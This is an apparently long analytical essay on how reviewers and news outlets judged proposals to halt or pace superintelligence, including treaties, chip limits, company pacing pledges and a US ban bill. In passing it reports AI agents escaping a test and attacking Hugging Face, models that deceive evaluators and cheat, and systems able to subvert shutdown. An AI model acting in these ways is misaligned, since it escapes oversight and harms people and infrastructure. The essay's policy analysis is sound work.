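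The *New Zealand Listener*'s reviewer seems to have judged a different proposal from the one in the book. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, attributed the case for air strikes to "a recent New York Times op-ed" by Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky made that case in a *TIME* essay in March 2023. The other measures in the review, closing large clusters and banning large training runs, also resemble the essay more than the book. The review does not mention that the book proposes an agreement between governments, or that it calls for inspections.

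Transformer partly blamed the authors for the alarm, for describing their policies "in the most shocking way possible". Its reviewer thought they should have pointed out that threats of force implicitly back all international agreements. That claim is too sweeping, since countries keep many treaties because they benefit from them. It is truer of nuclear weapons, and comparing the proposal to governments' existing efforts to stop their spread would have given readers a familiar standard for judging it.

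### Is a treaty needed at all?

Reviewers who did not believe in the danger had little reason to study the treaty. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* never mentions it, but makes the most careful argument against needing one, because it accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence fairly soon and examines what would happen next.

The review argues that intelligence alone does not bring control. Living organisms, wars and elections are so complex that even a superhuman AI could not predict them perfectly. It would have to run experiments in the real world, which are slow and often fail. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments have. Rival companies would probably have similar models within months, and people could use those models to defend themselves. According to the review, the important question is whether the best AI would be far smarter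 than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

If that is right, a halt is unnecessary, and an incomplete one could even be harmful, because a secret project would face no AI of similar ability. But people would have to trust the second-best AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, according to Kraus, that nobody would know how to steer any of these systems, which might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. The disagreement is therefore about alignment, and the treaty's terms could not settle it.

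Chilson denied the danger for a different reason. He argued that predicting the world and acting on it are separate abilities, just as Google Maps can predict a journey time but cannot drive the car. Language models only predict, he wrote, and the parts that let AI agents act are conventional software that engineers understand. This argument was weak by early 2026, when developers were also training the models themselves to carry out tasks.

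His political objection does not depend on it. He called the proposed controls "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and thought enforcing them would put the world on a permanent war footing, a worry that someone who took the danger seriously could share. Because he objects to what the treaty would do if it worked, his review does not count as *naive*.

### Would governments sign it?

Roose put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, but he saw "essentially no chance" of stopping AI development through treaties and strict controls on chips. The Trump administration wanted to speed AI up, he wrote, and "doomer" had become an insult in Washington. He expected a different president to face much the same problem, because hundreds of millions of people were using products like ChatGPT with no sign of disaster. Without an obvious catastrophe, he thought, the benefits would seem too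 clear and the risks too abstract to stop development.

His argument is entirely about political will. He did not claim that inspectors would fail to find data centres, and his profile does not mention China. He qualified his prediction by allowing that an obvious catastrophe might change people's minds, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the world would get such a useful warning.

McLauchlan agreed that a moratorium was unlikely, but attributed this to money. Seven of the largest American technology companies had bet heavily on AI, and he thought nobody would write off so much shareholder value even if "the future of the species" were at stake. But the decision to sign a treaty would belong to governments, which have often imposed costs on powerful industries. His argument therefore depends on these companies being able to stop their governments from acting, and he did not argue that they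 could.

Collier, who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously, reported that mainstream AI safety organisations think policies like the chip limit "can't be implemented". She did not explain why they think so. Her review only narrowly counts as *naive*, because she was describing other people's opinion and her main complaint was about the book's reasoning.

### Would it be strong enough?

None of the ten reviewers objected that the treaty was too weak for the danger the book describes, although the book could be used to support that objection. Collier noted that, in MIRI's view, a superintelligent AI could improve its own code so much that its supply of computing power would be "largely irrelevant". If better code can make up for fewer chips to that extent, a limit on chips may delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

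The authors half concede this, which is one reason they want to ban research as well.

A related objection is that countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI. MIRI's technical governance team answers that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. That answer also depends on superintelligence requiring advanced chips, so it becomes less convincing as training becomes cheaper.

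Reviewers probably missed this criticism because few of them accepted the book's account of the danger. A critic who puts the risk at 5 per cent is more likely to complain that a worldwide ban is excessive than that it has gaps.

### Is it worth attempting?

Kelsey Piper made the strongest case for pursuing a treaty, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She knows and likes Yudkowsky but agreed with only about half the book. She was "not optimistic" that the world would give up the wealth AI researchers promise without proof that superintelligence was possible, near and impossible to control. She still wanted the United States to forbid companies from building it and to work with other countries to stop anyone else from doing so.

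Piper's reasoning does not require near-certain extinction. Companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence, some of their leaders admit that it could be deadly, and in her view "these are not their risks to take". If Microsoft were running a nuclear weapons programme, she argued, people would not shrug and say that it was probably exaggerating its progress. The comparison works well as an argument for a national ban but helps less with a treaty, because Congress can stop Microsoft but has no authority over a laboratory in China. Piper did not explain how other governments might be persuaded, so her review also counts narrowly as *naive*, although she favoured the goal.

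Much of the dispute over timing depends on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. If a laboratory could create it suddenly and by accident, governments cannot safely wait for proof. Piper called this the weakest part of the book's case. Collier made a similar criticism, noting that the book gives the idea of a rapid jump in ability only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on such a jump, but she disagreed. If progress is more gradual, governments could reach an agreement later, with better evidence. Kraus thought that lost jobs, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could alarm the public and lead governments to act before superintelligence existed.

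Transformer's reviewer also had some sympathy for the proposal, calling its remedies "draconian" but completely understandable given what the authors believe. The reviewer agreed that developers must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe, but complained that the book spends too little time explaining why governments should choose these measures over others. The review does not discuss whether governments would agree to them.

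| Review or profile | International agreement mentioned? | Measures described | Feasibility | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT Next (Roose, *The New York Times*) | Yes | Chip controls; bombing | "Essentially no chance" | Naive |
| Ball (*The Spectator*) | Only "commitments" between superpowers | Tracking research; military strikes | Relies on trust and risks nuclear war | Naive |
| McLauchlan (*New Zealand Listener*) | No, only a moratorium | Closing clusters; banning large training runs; air strikes | "Unlikely" | Naive |
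| Collier (*Asterisk*) | International monitoring | Eight-chip limit | Others think it "can't be implemented" | Naive, narrowly |
| The Argument (Piper) | Yes | Accounting for every data centre | Not optimistic without proof of the danger | Naive, narrowly |
| Reason (Chilson) | International coalition | Eight-chip limit; research ban; force | Not judged; opposed as authoritarian | Remedy not assessed |
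| Transformer | Yes | Eight-chip limit; ban on publishing research; force | Not judged | Remedy not assessed |
| Kraus (*Lawfare*) | Yes | Chip monitoring; research shutdown | Not judged | Remedy not assessed |
| Understanding AI | No | None | Not raised | No remedy reported |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* (excerpt from *The Washington Post*) | No | None | Not raised | No remedy reported |

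### The authors' reply

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer critics who call the treaty unrealistic. Their short answer is "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would gain nothing by building it in secret, and so would want a treaty and help enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that sceptics imagine a leader who faces different odds, such as a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. They accept that some government might take that bet. If each outcome is weighted by its probability, the bet looks attractive unless extinction is at least 19 times as bad as the prize is good. If the chance of extinction were 99.5 per cent, the figure Yudkowsky gave Roose for his own risk of being killed by AI, the prize would have to be more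 than 199 times as good as extinction is bad.

Roose puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, close to the odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares think a government might gamble. Their reply therefore gives him no reason to expect a treaty unless he changes his mind about the danger. They also admit that "there is a question" whether world leaders will come to believe them. Roose's prediction that leaders won't is compatible with what Yudkowsky and Soares say would follow if they did.

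Even two governments that each put the risk of extinction at only 5 per cent might prefer an agreement to halt over a race that exposes both to that risk and that at most one can win. Each would remain tempted to cheat, so they would need more inspections than two governments that shared the authors' fears.

"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" relies on deterrence to stop leaders who never accept the danger. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a sceptical government would probably not defy them. That could restrain a small country, but it assumes that the great powers already agree.

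"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" also cites North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them because it knows that a nuclear war would have no winners. The example supports the argument less than the book suggests. North Korea did build the forbidden weapon, and the world survived because the country did not use it. If superintelligence kills everyone once someone builds it, governments will have no chance to hold back after it is built.

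In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher was more cautious about precedents. He said that citing earlier agreements was not meant to show that a treaty would be easy. He conceded that AI has a much larger market than the technologies they restricted, and perhaps a larger perceived benefit. But he said that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies. Like the authors' reply, this argument can influence only governments that expect superintelligence to be misaligned.

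### A prophecy or a proposal?

Six of the ten headlines were about doom, either asking whether the end was coming or saying that it was not. Three named the book or commented on its quality. The only headline about stopping AI was the one *The New York Times* gave Roose's profile, which Currier (2025) recorded on his ethics blog as *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. The Indian reprint's headline kept the doom but left out the proposal to stop AI.

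Other coverage was similar. National Public Radio headlined Kaste's story *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, and a piece in the American edition of The Spectator called Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom". Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", and Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* praised it as scathing.

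Yudkowsky's own statements supported the description. On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", in a post that some people took for an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Roose and Kraus both quoted the post. Kraus began and ended his review with it, and wrote that Yudkowsky's pessimism had "remained stable" since.

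That is probably true of his pessimism about alignment, but a treaty is a plan for a world in which nobody has solved alignment. Kaste reported that Soares and a colleague had given up on alignment and were taking the "last-ditch route" of writing a book to beg humanity to stop. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (August 2025) instead described "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time". He was talking about time to develop technical safeguards, and someone who has lost hope in those can still think that governments could ban the technology.

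The 2022 post was bleaker than that, because it also called survival "unattainable". The book says that "the situation is not hopeless" and that people can still prevent superintelligence, in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*. None of the ten reviewers quoted that line, but Roose noticed a change, writing that Yudkowsky seemed to his friends less inclined to give up on humanity.

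The title is conditional, since everyone dies only *if* somebody builds superintelligence. Chilson dropped the condition when he wrote that the authors think AI research will "inevitably" produce machines that kill everyone. The omission is somewhat understandable, since Kraus quotes the authors as saying that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and a reader could easily miss that they mean this will happen only if governments don't intervene.

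It is hard to tell how much the title and Yudkowsky's reputation influenced the reviewers, because the book's structure would have had a similar effect. By Collier's account, about two thirds of the book is an argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. Much of the detail about the treaty is on the book's website, which readers reach through codes at the end of each chapter. The Argument doubted that many people would follow them. Even there, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* calls the measures "first-draft ideas". A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the authors cared most about the warning.

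The American edition is subtitled "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The British subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", sounds more like an argument for a policy. McLauchlan reviewed the British edition and still gave the moratorium's chances only one short paragraph, but one review is too few to show that the subtitle made no difference.

In the excerpt published by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the *Washington Post* review called the book "less a manual than a polemic" and its instructions "vague". It then said that AI is here and "there's no undoing that". But the treaty does not try to undo existing AI. The excerpt ends by suggesting that the book contains too few tactics for living with AI, without mentioning that the book calls for governments to ban the next stage of AI.

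Roose ended his profile with Yudkowsky saying that he would call the book a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty. Anything else, Yudkowsky said, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". A few paragraphs earlier, Roose had told readers that such a treaty would not happen.

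## Does coverage change when companies and legislators make the call?

Most of the people who called for a halt in 2023 and 2025 had no power to impose one. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry, and two members of the US Congress put a ban on superintelligence into a bill. Reporters then paid more attention to whether restraint was possible. Five of the ten news reports counted below assess a proposal's chances in some way, compared with two of eight on the pause letter and one of nine on the October 2025 statement. But these assessments are mostly about politics in Washington and include little about how the United States and China could check on each other. The ten reports are not a random sample, and two come from the same news site.

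### What the companies and legislators proposed

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the most far-reaching slowdown plan in July. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

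Amodei's call for pacing followed on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

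He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

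In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. He also wanted a "speed limit", under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using its newest model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks.

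A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say who would set or enforce the limits, and called the right level a question that "society must answer".

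The legislators went further than either company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a court could also dissolve a company that broke it, and the United States would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

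### Could it work?

Bloomberg gave the most favourable assessment, in a report that The Business Times, Singapore's main business newspaper, ran as *‘Beyond our control’*. Its reporters wrote that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections, along with public concern, had made Congress more likely to pass AI safety legislation. They described what Amodei wanted the law to require, and nobody in the report called those requirements unworkable. The report only narrowly counts as *achievable*, because Congress could pass a law that restrains no one.

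Bloomberg mentioned China because Amodei was backing three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Bloomberg did not ask whether China might slow down too. The draft treaty relies on much the same tracking to verify a halt, but Bloomberg described it only as a way to keep chips from China.

Before the elections, the Associated Press had been less hopeful about the Sanders–Casar bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published by the Los Angeles Times, it reported that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The report counts as *naive*, but only narrowly, because its doubt is about whether the bill could pass, and a law that passed would bind every American company at once.

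The agency found supporters inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Employees like these are good sources on the danger and the mood in the laboratories, but other experts would have to judge whether inspectors could enforce a ban.

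The Axios report counts as *naive* because most of it is about what the plan would do, and it doesn't resolve the obstacles it raises. It described both a deal and a way to check compliance, which would normally suggest *achievable*, but it ended with a deadlocked Congress, an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China. Kokotajlo did not say how to overcome these obstacles. He said it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen", which comes close to calling the plan a gesture.

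The progressive American news site Common Dreams did include an answer when it reported the usual argument that the United States cannot let China get to superintelligence first. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. The site's report on the reaction quoted Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause. He said that China was also concerned about existential risk, and that "giving up on international policy prematurely is a loser attitude".

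This justifies the word "achievable" only in a narrow sense. A shared fear gives two governments a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't let either check whether the other has stopped.

Three reports on OpenAI's post, two from India and one from Argentina, show how little had changed elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* and Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) all set out the two principles accurately and mentioned OpenAI's proposed measure of capability, perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text. NDTV Profit reported Altman's admission that this was a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, but did not ask what the details might be.

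Reporters had plenty to ask. A model's perplexity depends on the text it has to predict, so the companies would need a common test, and somebody would have to run it on unreleased models. OpenAI, one of the competitors, had even given the reason for such questions when it complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the trust problem at the centre of the race.

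Reports on the bill had more provisions to describe, and sometimes got them wrong. MeriTalk explained that the new department would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to subvert shutdown commands. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reversed the meaning by saying the department would direct the elimination of "shutdown commands" themselves.

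| Report | Subject | What it includes about feasibility | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Business Times (Bloomberg) | Amodei's second essay; OpenAI's post | Midterm results make legislation likelier | Achievable, narrowly |
| Common Dreams, November | Wang's warning; demands for a pause and a ban | The China objection and a reply | Achievable, narrowly |
| Los Angeles Times (AP) | Sanders–Casar bill | "Long odds" in Congress | Naive, narrowly |
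| Axios | AI Futures Project's plan | Verified slowdown; political obstacles unanswered | Naive, narrowly |
| Common Dreams, December | Amodei's second essay; Sanders–Casar bill | Experts think pacing would fail to prevent catastrophe | Naive about pacing |
| MeriTalk | Sanders–Casar bill | Regulator, penalties and foreign agreements, without comment | Remedy not assessed |
| ExecutiveGov | Sanders–Casar bill | The same | Remedy not assessed |
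| NDTV Profit | OpenAI's post | Altman: details "will matter a lot" | Remedy not assessed |
| Republic World | OpenAI's post | Only the competitive cost of OpenAI's own pause | Remedy not assessed |
| Infobae | OpenAI's post | OpenAI: shared standards would protect cautious companies | Remedy not assessed |

### Names in the headlines

Of 21 headlines about these calls, 18 still name a company, an executive or a legislator behind them. Some don't name a specific measure, such as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), which ends with "is a 'warning sign that we need to slow down'". Others do, including two by Constantin in The Next Web, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Reuters also used "speed limit" in a headline that Parekh (2026)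 quoted in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Only the headline of CNA's explainer addresses how difficult a slowdown would be.

The names in the coverage are more useful than they were in 2025, because Amodei and Altman can delay a training run and Prince Harry could not. Landymore (2026) joked about this in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, for the technology site Futurism: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is partly fair, since Altman can slow his own company, but it leaves out his argument that common standards are needed because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

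Reporters asked most directly whether a proposal could work when they wrote about people who had designed a mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. In August, a month before Amodei's first essay, *TIME* published Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), about engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Perrigo's 2023 report on the pause letter had described no way to check compliance. In November, the science magazine Nautilus published *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two academics about how to enforce a ten-year pause built into AI chips. These stories suggest that whether reporters ask this question depends at least as much on the existence of a mechanism as on the fame of the person making the proposal.

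### Counting votes

The Associated Press and Bloomberg covered different proposals, but both judged the chances of passage by who controlled Congress. In their coverage, a ban had long odds while Republicans held Congress, and safety legislation became a realistic prospect after the Democrats won. This fits the indexing hypothesis, which holds that American reporters take the range of views they cover from officials. The hypothesis also predicts that reporters will cover both sides when officials disagree openly, as they did here, with Trump resisting oversight and Sanders and Casar demanding it.

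The hypothesis does not explain coverage of the company chiefs as well, since they are not officials. In its strict form, it predicts that their views would receive space only in proportion to official support, yet they were the main subject of most of the stories. If the hypothesis were extended to anyone with the power to act, it would predict little more than that reporters quote powerful people.

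Several other things had changed since October 2025. The attack on Hugging Face gave reporters an incident to write about, and Amodei's waiting period and the bill's prison terms gave them more to examine than a one-sentence statement had. Ten reports are too few to separate these influences from the effect of who was asking.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei wrote in his first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training". NDTV Profit's explainer *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* kept that distinction, reporting that he was "not calling for a halt". It also reported his view that any agreement with China must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

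Other coverage mixed the two ideas. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) opened by referring to "industry and government calls for a pause". An analysis in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* discussed Amodei's plan under the heading "The Politics of a Pause". Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, put the bill and technology executives' appeal to the United Nations in one headline. Someone reading quickly might think Amodei and Sanders wanted the same thing.

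In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The benefits and the safety claim explain why he doesn't want a pause, but only the point about authoritarian states bears on whether one is feasible. It assumes that those states would keep building AI during a pause, although he also proposes negotiating with them. He could reply that he expects them to agree only to limits far short of a halt.

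He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, and studying them for it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable today because current models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems.

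In the opinion article *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agreed that a pause was "always a fraught idea" because developers might resume from a worse position. But he thought pacing had its own problem, which was that "no one knows what that means". He argued that until somebody defines it, opponents will attack things that supporters do not want, and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive. The mixed-up headlines are a mild example of this confusion.

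The opposite case also appeared mainly as opinion. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, *TIME* published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), in which the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, several researchers raised the objection that fear of falling behind would soon end any pause between the United States and China, and answered it with a plan to stop making chips that can train new models. Neither article shows what the publication's own reporters thought.

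Among the news reports, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* distinguished most sharply between slowing AI and prohibiting it. It quoted Sanders, who said that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of merely easing off. His point is that a slowdown only delays the disaster. Amodei would answer that the delay gives engineers time to prevent it. They disagree about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe in that time, and a reporter cannot settle that by asking whether a slowdown is practical.

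The report also quoted experts who thought Amodei's plan would fail by its own standard. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators could not approve models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They feared that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

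The bill has the same problem, though nobody in the report raised it. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, an official has to decide which systems qualify. The Associated Press described the prohibited system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk, a system would qualify if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Both descriptions set a lower bar than the October 2025 statement, and MeriTalk's might cover systems that companies already sell. The draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting computing power instead.

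Common Dreams quoted Amodei, the best-known insider, as saying that a pause is infeasible, but it quoted no one who disputed this. Casar and Sanders replied that pacing was too weak. Readers therefore learned why some people want a ban, but not why anyone might think a pause is feasible.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics in 2023 suspected OpenAI's rivals of trying to hold back the leader, but in 2026 they suspected the leading companies of trying to hold back everyone else. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a Ukrainian explainer, treated who would benefit from regulation as one of its main subjects. It reported that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and had raised $81.3 billion.

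Opinion writers were harsher. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative American site Hot Air, charged that the new rules would give control of AI to auditors with close ties to Anthropic. But by the article's own summary of the plan, government agencies would either do the testing or license the organisations that did it. Officials could still license unsuitable ones, but Anthropic would not choose them.

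The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* made a stronger case by asking how anyone outside Anthropic could tell that the delay had happened. Only the company knew the original start date for its training run and would decide when the safety work was finished. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the investor risks in its October share prospectus. Meanwhile it kept releasing products. The blogger accepted that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and admitted that index fund purchases might explain some of the rise in Anthropic's share price that morning.

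Amodei answered that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI similarly said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". These are the companies' own claims, but embedded evaluators could test them, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. If the evaluators could publish what they found about the training schedule, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the company's account of the delay.

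Homeland Security Newswire raised the suspicion in the headline of its analysis, asking whether the slowdown was "a Safety Pause or a Strategic Retreat". It credited the 1975 Asilomar conference with helping to keep DNA research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, but argued that commercial rivals are far less willing to hold back than scientific ones. Its example was Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. That is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but also a reason to want inspectors, so it counts against only the part of Amodei's plan that companies carry out unsupervised.

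A rule that applied to all AI companies would benefit Anthropic by stopping less cautious rivals from overtaking it, but such a rule is meant to protect cautious companies. A company that would gain from a slowdown may therefore still be sincere in its concern, and its lobbying is better evidence of whether it is.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, examined that record in posts that Common Dreams quoted at length. He liked Amodei's essay but said Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in the essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law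 in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm. He also promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, but said he would love to be wrong. He suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

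## Is it accurate to report that rivals could not agree to stop?

Reporters who discussed feasibility mostly repeated one or more of four objections: China would not stop, nobody could detect cheating, companies would defect, and arms treaties fail. The first describes China's present policy fairly well but leaves out that the American government has also refused. The other three are weaker than they sound, at least for large training runs over the next few years. It is accurate to report that the two governments do not want to stop, but not that they would be unable to.

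### Would China refuse?

The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, one of President Trump's main advisers on AI, said in September 2026 that China had "already rejected" slowing down. China's public reaction to Amodei's first essay fits that description. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

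Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has given a good reason to expect the refusal to last. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* summarises his view that Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. American companies already use AI to develop better AI and fear losing control of the process. Chinese companies have much less computing power and think that point is a long way off. Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. A government with those priorities would see little reason to make concessions for a halt.

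Chinese observers also have grounds for suspicion. Amodei's essay said a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before. The paper gives an academic centre's view, not the government's, but it shows how easily a Chinese reader could see the proposal as a way to protect an American lead.

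The best reply is that Guo was answering American executives who wanted to slow down while staying ahead, so his words do not show what Beijing would do if Washington offered to stop too. Trump has made no such offer, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese officials recognise the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, a national standards committee has published a safety framework that names AI systems improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of tests. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and they give outside evaluators no continuing role during a model's training.

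The two governments did agree to open a dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the United States proposed that each country notify the other of certain security incidents. The summit produced no limit on development. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article published in The Indian Express that week, noted that Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, while Xi stressed keeping AI under human control. It described incident notification as the most feasible form of cooperation.

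A hotline is much less than an agreement to stop. But Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thought a formal agreement "may be near impossible", told the Associated Press that the two leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would make a later agreement easier. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either", which seems about right.

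American chip policy complicates the prospects for an agreement to stop. In November Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined restrictions a short-term "total lockdown" in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The restrictions might make China more willing to agree to a halt, because a country that cannot get chips gives up less by stopping. They also push China to make its own chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training its next models on in-house ones. As China builds more of the supply chain at home, other countries can learn less by watching the suppliers.

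### Could a cheat hide?

David Sacks argued that an AI agreement would be unlike nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The lack of trust matters less than he suggests. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust, provided each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The main question is therefore whether each side can verify the other's compliance, which depends on what a cheat would have to hide.

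In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" that could last about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus and co-wrote an opinion article about it for Mint. The proposal works as follows:

- Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
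- They make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. These chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and some could have a single approved model built into their circuits.
- Governments register the training chips that already exist and check that nobody trains new frontier models on them, until inference-only chips replace them.
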